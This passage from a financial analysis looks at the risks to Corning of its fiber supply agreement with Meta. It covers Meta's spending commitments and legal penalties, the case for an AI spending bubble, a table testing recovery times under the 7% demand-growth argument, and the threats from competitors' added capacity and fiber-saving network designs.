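| Further cloud computing, at most | $14.7 billion |

Meta's total commitments for purchases and leases nearly doubled in the six months to September. About $121 billion falls due in 2027, which is close to a year of Meta's cash from operations at the current rate. However, that cash figure already excludes money spent on some of these costs, such as electricity and rented computing.

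These commitments are mostly good for Corning. Meta will have to pay for the leased buildings whether or not it uses them, and it can't use them as data centers without cable. But much of the purchase total is for computing in other companies' data centers, and those companies choose their own fiber suppliers. The commitments also limit what Meta could cut if cash ran short. It would have to cut spending it had not yet signed for, which could include any Corning products above the agreed minimum.

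Lawsuits could take some of the cash. Meta will pay about $18 billion over the next decade to settle claims by US states about young people's safety. On October 21 a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay another $25 billion, more than four times the ceiling of the Corning agreement. Meta plans to appeal but has set aside an undisclosed amount for the penalty (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief has warned of further trials. These sums could delay some construction but would not stop it.

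Prometheus and Hyperion were under construction in January 2026, according to CNBC. Hyperion is easier to postpone because Meta is bringing its five gigawatts into service over several years. If Weeks's figure of 8 million miles of fiber covers the whole site, each gigawatt Meta postponed would delay orders for about 1.6 million miles.

### Is AI spending a bubble?

The most dangerous outcome for Corning is that several hyperscalers cut back at the same time. They are all betting on demand for AI, so whatever causes one to cut back is likely to affect the others. Corning could then no longer sell the cable intended for Meta to Amazon or Google.

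The case for a bubble begins with how fast spending has grown. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told clients that technology companies' infrastructure spending would rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut. Much of the return on this spending has yet to come. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that companies wanted far more capital than was available. In its 2003 report, Corning listed telecom companies' limited access to capital among the reasons its sales were hard to predict.

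Some AI companies resemble the telecom companies of 2000. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had $35.6 billion of debt repayments scheduled in June 2026, and its interest costs had more than doubled in a year. If lenders lost confidence, a company like that would have to stop building long before Meta did.

The largest buyers have profitable businesses that do not depend on selling AI. Meta's revenue grew 26% in the third quarter, and the company says AI is already improving its advertising. Companies building AI data centers are already short of computing power, whereas telecom companies in 2000 often laid fiber for traffic that had yet to arrive.

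This makes a wave of bankruptcies among Corning's main customers unlikely, but it protects Corning less against a pause in construction. If Meta built too much, it could survive by waiting a year or two for demand to catch up, and it would order very little fiber in the meantime.

Fiber makers could also be in trouble even if spending doesn't fall. If they expand enough to supply data center construction at Otto's figure of $1.2 trillion, but spending stays at its 2026 level, a record $790 billion, about a third of the capacity they built for data centers would be idle. Corning's capacity problem in 2001 began in much the same way, when the growth it had planned for didn't happen.

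### Testing the 7% argument

When CNBC asked about a possible slowdown, Weeks answered that demand for fiber has grown by about 7% a year on average, "so we'll find a good use for it". Corning repeated the remark on its website. The argument is that ordinary growth in telecom and other uses will eventually take up any factory capacity that data centers leave idle.

Demand will take longer to catch up with factory capacity if it falls further. If a factory can make 100 reels of cable and customers want only 80, demand has to grow by a quarter. At 7% a year, that takes 3.3 years.

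The next table applies the same calculation to Corning's optical business. It assumes that Corning's capacity matches its third-quarter sales rate of $9.5 billion a year, that prices stay the same, and that growth resumes immediately after the fall. The last column uses 4%, the growth in Corning's carrier sales that quarter, because Weeks's average includes data centers and this scenario excludes their growth.

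| Fall in demand | Demand as a share of capacity | Years to recover at 7% | Years to recover at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta stops buying $1.2 billion a year | 87% | 2 | 3 |
| Enterprise sales drop by half | 68% | 6 | 10 |
| The same, after Corning adds 20% to capacity | 57% | 8 | 14 |
| A repeat of 2000 to 2002 | 32% | 17 | 29 |

Weeks's argument is convincing if Corning loses only Meta's business. Two years of weak sales would be unpleasant but manageable, and other hyperscalers would probably buy much of the cable sooner. The argument is much weaker if hyperscalers cut back together. A slump of six to ten years would outlast Meta's scheduled payments, and Corning would have to pay for idle factories or close them.

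Corning's own history is another reason not to rely on an average. Its optical sales grew by about 6% a year from their low in 2002 to 2025, close to Weeks's 7%. From their peak in 2000, they grew by less than 1% a year. Prices and products changed a great deal over that time, so these figures are not a direct check on the 7%, but they illustrate how much the starting point matters to a company that has just expanded.

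Fiber sales can also collapse while demand for data keeps growing. Corning wrote in its 2003 report that demand for network capacity was still rising, even though its telecom sales had just fallen by 63%. Telecom companies had enough spare capacity to carry more traffic without buying more fiber.

Data centers are a little less likely to leave behind unused fiber that competes with new sales, because if Meta cancels a building, it never installs the cable. The exception is long routes between sites, where companies are laying cables with far more strands than they need at first.

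Weeks's argument also applies better to some factories than others. A telecom company could use fiber from Wilmington or Concord, and some could use dense cable from Hickory. Connectors designed for GPU servers have fewer other buyers. Corning can mothball a plant until demand returns. In 2003 it estimated that it could restart Concord within six to nine months of deciding to, but mothballing the plant had not saved its workers' jobs.

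### If Meta falls behind

Meta could also cut back on its own if its AI products fail. Weeks told CNBC that he was "not concerned about Meta being successful", because technical excellence, computing power and a willingness to commit to infrastructure matter most in the end. But he was being interviewed about a new deal with a major customer, so he was unlikely to express doubts about it.

Meta's release of Muse Wonder in October 2026 is better evidence in its favor. Meta describes Muse Wonder as its first frontier model, meaning one that competes with the most advanced AI systems. Meta can also use its GPUs to improve advertising even if rivals have better models.

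The planned non-voting shares would let Meta raise money while protecting Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times. Shareholders who dislike the spending will struggle to stop it, but Zuckerberg can also change the company's plans without their approval. Meta is already moving money out of its loss-making virtual reality business, the reason it changed its name from Facebook in 2021.

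If Meta lost out to Google or Amazon, those competitors would probably need more data centers. Corning could sell fiber to them instead, as long as the AI industry as a whole kept growing.

### Too much fiber, or too little need for it

Other makers are also expanding, and most of their added supply should arrive around 2028. This could hurt Corning by lowering prices, even if the company keeps all its orders. In 2002, excess capacity pushed down prices, especially for fiber and cable, and Corning's gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) fell to 19%, from 42% in 2000.

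A contract with fixed prices would protect Corning at first. But if the market price fell well below the contract price, Meta would be paying more than competitors that had waited to buy, and would have a strong reason to ask for new terms. Corning's best defense is to keep selling products that rivals cannot easily copy. That defense is stronger for complete cable systems than for the fiber itself.

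New network designs could reduce demand for fiber even if construction continues. In the earlier estimate for Louisiana, the total length of fiber would fall by half if links between GPU servers and their first switches used four fibers each instead of 16. Meta could do this with transceivers that send several colors of light down each fiber. Those transceivers cost more, but the recent increases in fiber prices make them more attractive.

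Corning responds that it also sells the new designs. Its multicore fiber would replace several strands with a single, more valuable strand, and optical links inside racks would add far more connections than better switches are likely to remove. But Corning does not control when customers adopt each design, and they could adopt the ones that save fiber first.

The companies set the agreement's ceiling in dollars, which may help Corning. If Meta's minimum is also in dollars, a more efficient network would not reduce what Meta owes, and Meta would have to spend the money on other Corning products or on more data centers.
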